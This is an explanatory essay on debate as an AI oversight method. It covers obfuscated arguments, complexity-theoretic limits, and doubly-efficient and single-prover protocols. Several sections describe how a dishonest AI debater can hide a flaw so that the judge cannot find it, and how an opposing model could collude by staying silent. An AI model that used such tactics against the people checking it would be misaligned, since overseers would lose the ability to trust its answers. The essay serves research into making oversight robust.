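The conditioning rule lets Bob say accurately that he doesn't know where the flaw is, but it doesn't help him find it. The other rules help only if he already knows where it is. Barnes told Filan that the payments work by using the debaters' knowledge of which mistake is real, so that the judge doesn't have to guess. But Bob has to guess too when the argument is obfuscated. He can pay to choose a branch in every round, but he will usually reach a true claim and never earn the money back. His score then looks like that of a dishonest debater who keeps attacking a sound argument.

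Cross-examination fails for a similar reason. Alice isn't relying on a double meaning, so she can define her terms precisely and answer every question consistently. Bob learns exactly what she claims but still can't tell which claim is false. The scoring rule doesn't help much either, since Bob believes each step is very likely correct and so gives probabilities close to hers.

Barnes and colleagues had already met this difficulty by February 2020 and called it the "long computation problem". Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances must be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure,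 which should push the water farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and as the dishonest debater she didn't know where it was either.

The team did not want to depend on the judge finding the perpetual motion argument more convincing. They wanted judges to decide debates on one small claim, since laypeople are poor at weighing two large arguments about a subject they don't understand. Under the rules at the time, the judge also had to treat an argument as correct if Bob could not show a flaw in it.

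The team also gave a numerical version. Suppose the debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a short interval have some property, but can only estimate the count for most long ones. They do know the true total for one very long interval, and Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She estimates the count in each half and splits the surplus evenly between them, so each figure is about 4 too high. Bob can't estimate precisely enough to detect this, so he picks a half at random, and Alice splits that half the same way. After ten halvings there are 1,024 short intervals with roughly eight errors among them, so Bob has less than a 1% chance of ending on a wrong figure.

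### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano wrote out obfuscated argument trees for three physics questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The subclaims in these trees are Alice's answers to subquestions. In one tree, her top answer is "It speeds up", which rests on her answering "yes" to two subquestions. A tree is flawed if either one of Alice's answers is clearly worse than Bob's or her answers to a set of subquestions don't imply the answer above them.

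In all three trees, it is unclear at the early branch points which half contains the flaw, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node. A reader noticed that Bob's probabilities in the ball question were the same as those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt equally over the components. If Bob doubts both branches equally, he has no reason to prefer either one.

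The pipe debate shows how an expert can end up in this position. Barnes rejected the conclusion for reasons of energy, but the argument she had to refute was about pressure. She knew that a perpetual motion machine is impossible, but that is true whichever step of the pressure argument is wrong, so it did not help her identify the faulty step.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano partly expanded the trees of two honest arguments. In the tree with around 30 nodes, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. If thirty independent steps each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%. Alice can therefore cast doubt on Bob's whole argument while conceding that each step is very probably correct.

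The judge then has to decide whether a physics claim they barely understand is 96% likely or nearly certain. Suppose Bob gives a step 99.9% and Alice gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, Bob has the higher expected score only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the step is true. If Bob says 99.99%, the judge has to be at least 99.3% sure. Barnes and Christiano found that judges would often need to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they call "probably unreasonable".

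The other honest tree, for a puzzle about three icebergs, also had a practical problem, since it had more than 20 nodes and only one branch had reached a leaf. Its author thought Bob would probably lose if the debate ended at node 9, because the author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support that node. Bob would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. Even an expert with a true answer and time to prepare can easily write an argument with a weak step.

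### How much the experiments establish

The pipe debate and the trees are good evidence that the problem can arise with ordinary questions, outside cryptography, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. The researchers built the trees and judged for themselves that the flaws were hard to find. "We haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this," Barnes told Filan. She said they had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people need not be convinced. She was still pessimistic, and thought a debater could become good at producing such arguments with practice.

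An obvious test is to give the trees to other physicists and see whether they can find the flaws. A reader of Barnes and Christiano asked whether anyone had done this, and Barnes replied, "Not systematically," adding that she would be excited to see such experiments. She also warned that people may not be naturally good at building such trees, even if AI systems could be. If physicists found the flaws easily, that would count against these trees, but a more capable debater might still build better ones.

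The failures are also weak evidence about an average question, because of how the questions were chosen. Barnes and colleagues were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", and they avoided puzzles with a simple decisive argument. That is a sensible way to find faults in a set of rules, but it makes the honest argument more likely to be long.

Physics may be unusual as well. The same reader was surprised that an expert could generally build a flawed argument that an equally good expert couldn't fault, and wondered whether this was true only of physics. Barnes agreed with the reader's summary of the finding but offered no evidence from other subjects. Some subjects could be worse, judging by her interview with Filan. In a debate about mechanics, she might notice that an argument looked fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces,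 but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A lay judge is in that position in most technical subjects.

Barnes wrote in 2025 that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics, and that they could have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If two separate arguments each support an answer, an error in one doesn't undermine the other. The honest debaters' argument trees in 2020 may have been more fragile than necessary, and a judge might have been able to demand sturdier arguments without rejecting so many true answers.

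## What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Barnes and Christiano began the human experiments hoping that debate could settle problems in NEXP, a very large complexity class. By the end, they had concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only claims in MA, a much smaller class.

The class NEXP, which contains PSPACE, includes problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and can take exponential time to check. In a standard example, a short program generates an enormous list of conditions on an enormous list of yes-or-no entries, and the question is whether any choice of entries meets every condition. If the program labels the entries with 300-bit numbers, there are more entries than atoms in the observable universe.

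Suppose Alice says that such a choice exists. She can't write it out, and in an ordinary debate she could change an entry to suit whichever condition Bob disputed. Cross-examination prevents this, because Bob can ask separate copies of Alice for the entries. No copy knows what the others have answered, so they can stay consistent only by answering from one fixed list. If that list breaks a condition, Bob can point to that condition and ask the copies for the few entries it involves, and the judge will see that it fails. But Bob has to know which condition fails, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power to find out.

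MA is short for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He sends Arthur one proof of polynomial length, which Arthur checks in polynomial time and may use random numbers to check. If the claim is true, some proof convinces Arthur with probability at least two thirds, and if it is false, no proof convinces him with probability above one third. NP is the same class without the random numbers, so NP lies inside MA, which lies inside PSPACE. Roughly, a claim is in MA if it has a proof short enough to write out and check.

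Barnes and Christiano compare debate with a simpler method, in which the debaters write out their arguments in full and a model trained to imitate a human judge looks for errors. This requires enough computing power to go through every step. A reader suggested that the debaters write out their arguments in advance and then quote passages from each other's. Barnes agreed that this would work, but the time it takes grows with the length of the argument. A polynomial-time debater can write only polynomially many steps, which limits the method to the complexity class MA.

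The PSPACE and NEXP theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano call the MA limit a "complexity-theoretic analogy" and do not prove that it applies to every possible protocol. Later theorists have nevertheless pursued smaller goals. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a program can check in a limited time with the help of human judgements. Their protocol avoids going through the whole proof, but the saving is polynomial rather than exponential, as it was in the 2018 theorem.

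### Searching for one false leaf

A debater who has no idea where the flaw is can only check leaves at random. If one leaf out of N is false, checking k different leaves finds it with probability k/N. In a tree of a million leaves, a thousand checks have a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, and a 95% chance requires 950,000 checks.

The search is much easier if 10% of the leaves are false. Each random check then has a 90% chance of landing on a true leaf, so the chance that 29 checks all do is 0.9^29, or about 5%. Bob has about a 95% chance of finding a false leaf in 29 checks, whether the tree has a thousand leaves or a billion. If a fraction f of the leaves is false, he needs about 3/f checks for the same chance, which is about 300 checks if 1% are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

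Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Small arguments meet this condition because Bob can check nearly everything, and robust ones meet it because they are correct unless they contain many flaws. Suppose a claim rests on 1,000 measurements and would still be true if 99 of them were wrong. If the claim is false, at least 100 measurements are wrong, and 29 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding one. If the claim depends on all 1,000, a single wrong measurement can make it false, and Bob needs 950 checks for the same chance of finding it.

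An honest robust argument may also contain a few errors, so finding one does not always show that the argument is false. The judge has to estimate the error rate instead. If honest arguments have errors in about 2% of their leaves and false ones in at least 10%, the judge would expect 100 random checks to find about two errors in an honest argument and ten or more in a false one. The number of checks needed still doesn't depend on the size of the tree.

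Recursion doesn't help a debater who has to guess. In a tree of width q with one false leaf, Bob has a 1/q chance of choosing the right branch at each step. After d steps, his chance of reaching the false leaf is 1/q^d, the same as if he picked one of the q^d leaves at random. With ten subclaims per step and six steps, he succeeds in one debate in a million on average.

One could try to compensate by giving Bob a huge reward for finding a flaw. If he gained a million points for succeeding and lost one point for failing, he would roughly break even against an obfuscated argument and lose against an honest one. But training would have to run several million debates for this difference to show up reliably. This is why Barnes and Christiano think debate may handle arguments too large for an unaided person, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computation used in training.

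### Why human judgement has to be a black box

Complexity theorists can make a single hidden error easy to find. They write true as 1 and false as 0, and replace "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These expressions give the usual answers when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also work for other numbers. For example, if x is 3 and y is 5, "x and y" becomes 15.

A checker can then ask a prover for polynomials that summarise large parts of a formula, working with remainders after division by a large prime. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points. The checker picks a point at random, so a prover who gave a wrong polynomial almost certainly has to defend a false value there. An error that affected one case in a million now affects nearly every point, so the checker doesn't have to know where to look. The proof that a checker can verify any PSPACE claim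 with one untrusted prover depends on this method.

The polynomial method fails when some of the steps are human judgements. A person can say whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, but not what the answer would be if "true" were replaced by 3. The single-prover theorem therefore fails when a step is a black box, as human judgement is. The proof for two competing debaters still works, because it only requires the judge to answer ordinary questions. Two cooperating provers who can't communicate with each other can establish the answers to problems in NEXP, but that proof also uses polynomials and fails with a black box. Competing debaters who can cross-examine each other can establish these answers even with a black box.

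A result *relativises* if it still holds when every party has access to the same black box. Debate researchers use this as a rule of thumb for which theorems could apply to human supervision. Someone may find a non-relativising result that also applies, which would be valuable because methods that do not relativise are often stronger. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the polynomial method could be adapted to people, since one would essentially have to "read the code" behind their judgements. They are more open to other ways of relaxing the black-box assumption, though their own lower bound on how much work it takes to check fragile arguments depends on it.

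Another possibility is to turn an unstable argument into a stable one. Error correction can turn a computation that a single fault would ruin into one that survives many faults. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether similar theorems could work for arguments in ordinary language.

### What the debaters know and people do not

According to Irving, theoretical models of debate usually assume that some procedure would give a safe answer if people could run it in full. That would take too many resources, so a protocol has to skip steps. A single black box can represent the human judgements in this procedure, but not what the debaters know or don't know.

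*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, therefore adds a second oracle. The first, H, gives human judgements, and the second, D, represents shortcuts that the AI debaters have learned. Either can answer yes, no or "I don't know". D gives the same answer as H whenever H answers yes or no, and it also answers some questions that H can't. A program can justify each of D's answers in steps that a person can judge.

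Brown-Cohen and Irving have a reason to think that such a justification exists. The extended Church-Turing thesis holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If this is right, a version of the AI's reasoning made of human judgements need not be exponentially longer than the original, but it could still be far too long to use. If the AI takes t steps and the human version takes t^100 steps, nobody can write out the human version for any t of practical interest.

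Recursion should let Alice write out only a small part of the full justification. Suppose she solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which relies on an answer from D, and justifying each answer takes another 1,000 steps. The full justification has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice writes out the 1,000 steps behind that one. Bob disputes one of those and the judge checks it. Alice has written only 2,000 steps. With k levels, she writes k × 1,000 steps, while the full justification has 1,000^k.

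But Alice can also write a solution in which every step depends on a question that D can't answer. She fills in a yes or no each time and gets one wrong. Consulting D doesn't show Bob which answer is wrong, so to be sure of finding the error, he has to make Alice justify all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million.

If D could answer every question that Alice used, Bob would find the error and recursion would work. Recursion might also work if Bob could show that Alice claims to know things she doesn't. Testing a fresh copy of her on problems whose solutions he secretly knows was meant to do this. That test requires an assumption about which problems come up in debates, and Brown-Cohen and Irving show how one plausible version of that assumption fails.

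The attempt assumes that every problem is about as likely to come up as its opposite, which asks for something that would *not* solve the original. Bob can then pick any problem and any candidate solution. He poses the original problem if the candidate solves it and the opposite problem if it doesn't, so he always has a solution to the problem he poses. But the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. A computer can quickly find out whether two towns are connected by a route of at most k roads. The opposite problem asks for a route of more than k roads that doesn't visit any town twice, and this is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Under this assumption, the debaters would have to solve problems that nobody expects them to solve.

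The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues makes the weaker assumption that, for nearly all questions of the kind under debate, some debater can correctly answer every subclaim in an honest argument. Dishonest arguments may still contain subclaims that nobody can answer. This fits the problem better, because an honest Alice can choose subclaims she understands, but a dishonest Alice can't be forced to. The assumption isn't enough by itself, so the paper adds a condition on how robust the honest argument must be.

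### Worst cases and typical cases

Complexity classes describe worst cases, so an algorithm that fails on a few strange instances does not count as solving the problem, even if nobody ever encounters those instances. One could therefore argue that the MA limit matters little for trained AI systems, which will mostly debate ordinary questions.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, make a related criticism of the whole theory. They think it unlikely that any AI system, however capable, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, since the extended Church-Turing thesis applies to AI systems too. If a system appears to solve an NP-hard problem, as in their example of AlphaFold predicting protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. They conclude that an AI system's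 advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned than from raw computation.

This is a strong objection to treating the PSPACE theorem as a forecast, but a weaker reason to dismiss obfuscated arguments, because they don't require worst-case problems. Factoring, for instance, seems to be hard for nearly all products of two large random primes. Alice also chooses the subclaims, even when the question is ordinary. If training rewards her for winning, it will favour subclaims that Bob handles badly, and these may be much harder than anything a user would ask.

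Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) say that obfuscation is "not merely a theoretical concern" and is likely to emerge from training in some settings. As evidence, they cite its appearance in the human debate experiments, which weren't designed to produce it. Barnes and Christiano likewise say that being restricted to MA caused serious problems in those debates, though they admit the restriction may sound academic. Both papers rely on the same small set of experiments, so they don't show how often trained models would obfuscate.

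The case for optimism is that Alice's computing power is limited too, so she may rarely find suitable subclaims in a subject both debaters understand well. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that protocols could exploit the fact that debates will be about problems like those in the training data, but they don't have a protocol that does this.

The deeper the tree, the better Bob has to understand the subject. If he picks the false branch 90% of the time at each step, he reaches the flaw in only 12% of twenty-step debates, compared with 82% if he picks it 99% of the time. A debater could therefore understand a subject well and still lose most deep debates about it. Barnes and Christiano did not measure how often their human debaters picked the false branch.

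A debater can know the answer to the main question without being this accurate about the subclaims, as Barnes found in the pipe debate. Li and colleagues add that finding a flawed subclaim may take far more computation than creating the subclaims.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

Lechner and colleagues' main complaint is that theorists usually prove an honest debater has a winning strategy when the judge is known, but not that the debater can learn this strategy through training. In practice, debaters also have to learn how the judge decides.

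In Lechner and colleagues' model, each round starts with a yes-or-no question. Alice proposes an answer and argues for it, Bob argues against it, and the judge rules on which answer is correct. The debaters see the ruling but never the true answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers Alice proposes over many rounds.

In one example, the question is the same every time and Alice has two arguments, one good and one bad. If she uses the good one, the judge rules for the true answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the bad one, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob names. Alice knows neither the true answer nor which argument is good, so she starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only when she loses.

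Suppose Bob wants to minimise his losses in the worst case, where Alice always has the true answer and the good argument. He loses every round of that case whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good, including agreeing with her. But a quarter of the time, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob agrees with her then, she wins every round and never changes her answer. So on average, at least a quarter of her answers are wrong however long the training lasts.

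Lechner and colleagues fix this by judging Bob on his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. He then does best by always contradicting Alice, and she proposes at most 1.5 wrong answers on average over all of training. For another family of judges, though, opposing debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

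These examples are small and artificial, so they show that adversarial training can fail but not that it usually does. Cooperation is also hard to rely on as a remedy, because the cooperating debaters in this model already share the goal of getting the answer right, whereas debate is supposed to work even when an AI would rather win than tell the truth.

Their result about mistaken judges may matter more in practice. In ordinary online learning, the learner is told the answer after each prediction, and if k of those answers are wrong, a good learner makes about k mistakes plus a smaller term. Wrong rulings can do much more damage in debate. For any d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct judges from whom the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every ruling is right, but a number proportional to d × k if k rulings are wrong. When d is large, the debaters can be wrong in far more than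 1% of debates even if the judge errs in only 1%.

None of these results depends on limits to the debaters' computing power, so obfuscation is an additional difficulty. If Bob is honest but can't find the flaw in Alice's argument, he will lose almost every round, whichever subclaim he disputes. He therefore learns almost nothing from the rulings about how to choose better next time.

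## Making the debater write out the whole argument

In a recursive debate, Alice never writes out most of her argument, so Bob has to guess which of her subclaims would fail if she did. One remedy is to make her first write out the whole argument, down to steps a person could check, and then let Bob point to a wrong step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023; presented at ICML 2024) turns this idea into protocols and proves what they guarantee.

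Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read the whole contract for one training label would be far too expensive. The researchers want an expert to read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

In a "doubly efficient" debate, the judge does very little work, and an honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem directly would take. A dishonest debater must lose even with unlimited computing power.

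### What each debater does

The debaters and the judge all have the same program M and input x. M can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps query the human-judgement oracle. Alice claims that M outputs 1, and Bob disputes it.

Alice runs M and writes down the result of every step. Bob also runs M, compares his results with hers, and names one step that does not follow from the entries it depends on. The judge looks up those entries and carries out that step. If the step calls for a human judgement, a person answers that one question. Alice wins if her entry is correct.

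If M really outputs 0, Alice's record must contain a wrong step, because a record with no wrong steps would end in 0. Bob finds it by going through the record in order. If M outputs 1 and Alice is honest, every step Bob could name is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that keeps the recursion. Alice states the complete state of the program halfway through its run, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. Bob can pick the right half without guessing because the program has only one correct halfway state, which he can compute. In an obfuscated argument, Alice chooses the subclaims herself.

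The table gives the bounds, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps, S is the amount of memory M uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle. K measures how strongly M's output depends on small changes in how people answer.

| Protocol | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the run | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full record | T log T | l log T | constant |
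| Full record, uncertain judgements | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the first two rows, the honest debater always wins. In the third row, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 if her claim is false.

Alice can also propose a solution w, which theorists call a witness, so that M only has to check w instead of solving the problem. For example, if a researcher asks for a plan to find out whether caffeine helps students learn, w is the plan with a justification of each part, and M checks the justification before carrying out the plan. The bounds are essentially the same, but they assume that an honest Alice already has a good w.

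### A run of a million steps

Suppose T is 1,000,000. For a language model, the record is the text it produces, so a step is roughly one token (a word or part of a word), and a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Suppose also that running M involves 1,000 questions that need human judgement, each 500 tokens long.

Alice has to produce all one million tokens. Bob goes through a run of the same length and then names one step. Naming it takes 20 bits, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The bound T log T comes to about 20 million basic operations for each debater, ignoring constant factors.

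If Bob disputes one of the human judgements, a program fetches the question's 500 tokens, and a person reads them and answers. The tokens' addresses take up about 10,000 bits, but nobody has to read the addresses. If each question takes five minutes, answering only the disputed one avoids the 83 hours needed to answer all 1,000.

*Debate is efficient with your time* gives an exact count of the bits the judge must read when the computation consists only of logic gates, with no human judgements. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate. If there are a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn which one Bob named and three more for its claimed output and two inputs. The total is about 23 bits, compared with about 33 for a billion gates.

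The halving version needs only about 20 rounds for a million steps, but the judge has to look at a complete program state in each round. If a state is 100,000 bits, the judge has to look at two million bits in total, so this version is useful only for programs that need little memory.

### Why obfuscation fails, and the price

Under these rules, Alice can no longer divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into intervals and let Bob choose one. To claim that an interval contains no factor, she has to give steps that the judge could check, and ruling out every factor by trial division would take around 10^308 divisions. If she omits those steps, Bob can dispute the claim because no earlier line establishes it, even if he doesn't know whether the interval contains a factor. An honest debater can still argue that RSA-2048 is composite, since a primality test needs only a few thousand multiplications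 and the proof that the test is reliable is short.

Alice can still write an argument whose flaw she doesn't know. But if she can write it out, Bob can read all of it, so he will find the flaw even if it is in only one of a million steps. He no longer has to choose a branch without knowing what is below it.

This method works only if the whole argument is short enough for the debaters to write. It still greatly reduces the judge's work but no longer reduces the debaters' work, and it stays within the MA limit that Barnes and Christiano described.

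Requiring the debater to write out the whole argument excludes some of the cases people most want debate for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their theorems apply to computations that a person could have verified by reading the entire record. A very capable system might reach an answer quickly by a route that has no record short enough for a person to check. In their 2024 conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still list obfuscated arguments as future work.

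An honest Alice also has to predict human judgements almost perfectly. If she has a 99.9% chance of getting each of the 1,000 judgements in the example right, she has a 37% chance of making no mistakes. A single mistake lets Bob beat her, even if it doesn't change her final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume the debaters are too accurate, and leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

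### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question, so a step may have no single correct entry. The protocol for uncertain judgements, in the last row of the table, treats each human answer as random, which makes M's output random too. That output should be 1 with probability above 2/3 if Alice's claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false.

At each step, Alice states the probability p that the next entry is 1, which means "yes" if the step is a human judgement. The debaters then need a value for the entry to continue, and neither may choose it. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is random, so is the result. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p.

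Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute p. The judge then asks people the question many times, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from p. In the caffeine example, one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find one.

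How close is close enough depends on K. M is K-Lipschitz at the real oracle O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where z ranges over the possible questions, and M^O is M when O answers its questions. If nobody's chance of saying yes changes by more than one percentage point, M's chance of outputting 1 changes by less than K points.

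If M asks 1,000 people the same question, each with a 75% chance of saying yes, and takes the majority answer, K is about 4, because the chance of a yes has to fall by around 25 percentage points before the majority changes. If M instead requires a yes on each of 1,000 different judgements, and each is certain to be yes, K is about 1,000. Lowering each probability from 100% to 99.99% lowers the chance that all 1,000 are yes to about 90%.

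The number of human judgements the judge needs is proportional to K², so the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. Long conjunctive arguments don't meet this condition. Suppose Alice gives each of 1,000 steps a 99.99% chance of a yes when the true figure is 99.9%. She is claiming that the whole argument holds with probability 90%, when the real probability is 37%. Bob can see that she has exaggerated every step, but the difference on any one step is only 0.09 percentage points. The judge would need several thousand answers to detect it, more than if they asked all 1,000 questions once.

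Even when K is 1, the judge in the published protocol collects 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million. A million-step run involves at most a million questions, so having people answer all of them would take less work. The theorem guarantees only that the 20 million doesn't grow as the run gets longer. A more careful analysis might lower the number, but the protocol allows Alice an error of only 1/600 when K is 1, and estimating a percentage that precisely can take around 350,000 answers with any method of random sampling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of the proof, with different constants, in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

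### Checking a single prover

The protocols also assume that Bob objects when he finds an error. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) criticises debate for requiring two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. Equal ability matters less in doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater with modest computing power can beat an opponent with unlimited power, but the other requirements remain. If Bob would rather help Alice than win, he can say nothing about the false step, and the judge will accept her answer.

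Chen and colleagues remove Bob and have the judge question Alice alone, in a single-prover interactive proof. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved in 2025 that no efficient method of this kind works for every computation that relies on a black-box oracle. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore need an extra condition on either the computation or the oracle.

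They require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. When one answer affects which questions come later, those questions are recomputed before further errors are counted, so a single wrong answer doesn't make every later answer count as wrong.

In the simplest protocol for robust computations, Alice writes down every question and answer and sends the judge a Merkle hash of this record. A Merkle hash is a short fingerprint that lets her reveal any single entry later and prove that she hasn't changed it. She also gives a short cryptographic proof that she has a record with this fingerprint and that the program, using the answers in it, produces the output she claims. The judge then picks entries at random and checks their answers against the oracle.

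If Alice's output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. The judge needs about 3/ε checks for a 95% chance of finding one, just as Bob does when he searches a robust argument at random. Chen and colleagues use cryptography to stop Alice from changing her record after she sees which entries the judge picks, and to ensure that the judge doesn't have to rerun the program.

This protocol assumes that a dishonest Alice can't break the cryptography in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that works even if she has unlimited computing power, but it requires more work. If the questions fall into m levels, where a question can depend only on answers from earlier levels, the judge needs about σm/ε human judgements to reduce the chance of accepting a false output to 2^(−σ). The judge's running time is about σm(εND + 1/ε + n), where N is the total number of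 oracle questions, D is the length of the longest chain of operations in the computation and n is the length of the input. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors. If each judgement depends on the one before it, m equals N and the protocol saves the judge no work.

This protocol requires an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can represent. Alice commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all the questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point u and checks that F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u). As in other proofs that use polynomials, a single false answer makes the check fail at almost every point, so the judge will almost certainly catch it. The judge needs only one oracle query, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

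### Whether human judgement meets either condition

Actual human judgement doesn't meet the polynomial condition, because G(u) is usually not a question a person could answer. A database is more suitable, because mathematicians have a standard way to extend its entries to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the judge trusts has to compute it.

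Chen and colleagues present their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. One could train such a model to imitate human judgement and use it as the oracle. The judge would then check Alice's answer against the model's predictions, which may differ from what people would say.

Robustness is more plausible. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so an output that changes when a few human answers change isn't very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Some tasks are already robust. Suppose Alice sorts a million documents into two categories and reports which is more common. If the larger category always has at least 60% of the documents, at least 10% of the classifications would have to change to alter the result.

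Asking several people doesn't help much with a conjunctive argument, though. Majority votes protect against scattered mistakes, but Alice can put all her false answers on the same step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and five people judge each one. Alice can reverse the result by changing three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. With 101 people per step, she has to change 51 of 101,000, or 0.05%. However many people answer, she only needs to change about half the answers to one question, which is about 1/2,000 of the total. At that ε, the judge needs around 6,000 random checks, which is more work than asking each of the 1,000 questions once.

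The legal contract shows the difference between the two approaches. Chen and colleagues take the example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues and say that every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 10,000 passages and one bad passage is enough to reject it, a judge without Bob has to read nearly all of them to be reasonably sure of finding the bad one. If an honest Bob reads the whole contract, the judge only has to read one passage. Single-prover proofs therefore work best for robust arguments, where obfuscation was already least dangerous.

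Neither approach protects against mistakes that people make consistently. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that both define what is correct by human judgement. If most people overlook a certain kind of flaw, the oracle's answer is that there is no flaw, and Alice wins by agreeing with it. The 2026 paper instead treats the person as a judge who can make mistakes when carrying out a check. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Anyone using the method has to supply both rates.

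### When the judge takes over Bob's work

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (October 2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a single-prover argument. The judge runs the honest opponent, Bob, as a program, passes his messages to Alice, and decides as before. Alice still wins if she is honest, because she can beat every opponent, and still loses if she is dishonest, because the honest Bob beats every false claim.

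Bob is still needed, because without him the judge has to do his work. If the judge needed v oracle queries and Bob needed b, the combined judge needs v + b, and its running time is on the order of the sum of their running times. In the million-step example, the judge has to go through the entire run and get answers to all 1,000 questions. In the debate, Bob could use his own predictions of human judgement because a person checked the step he disputed. If the judge can't trust those predictions, a person has to answer the questions, which again takes 83 hours.

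The proof requires the honest Bob to be efficient, so it doesn't cover the 2018 debates in which he has unlimited computing power. When Bob's computing power is limited, including him as a second debater can save the judge a great deal of work, but a judge with enough time could establish the same things with Alice alone.

Chiesa and colleagues wanted the result for a question about privacy. For example, a company may want to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing its structure. Chiesa and colleagues show that a single prover can't do this for every computation that relies on a black box, even if the judge has as much time as the computation takes. Because of the collapse, debates with an efficient honest opponent can't do it either.

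They propose another way to check a single prover, which needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Whoever acts as the oracle, such as a physician or a laboratory, digitally signs each answer. Alice then proves that she has a complete run of the program in which every oracle answer carries a valid signature. The judge doesn't have to repeat any questions, and even one false answer in a million would expose her because she can't forge the signature.

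This saves time for the judge but not for the people who sign the answers. Alice can't predict a signature, so she needs a real signed answer to every query the program makes. That is reasonable for laboratory results that already exist, but if the program needs 1,000 new human judgements, people have to make all of them.

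## Prover-estimator debate: rewarding doubt about where the flaw lies

Prover-estimator debate asks Bob, the estimator, to judge how likely the parts of an argument are to be true instead of asking him to find the flaw. This is easier, just as a reviewer who can't find the bug in a large pull request can often still say which parts probably contain one and ask for more tests of those parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion of the 2018 proposal, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the subclaim on which the debate continues and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

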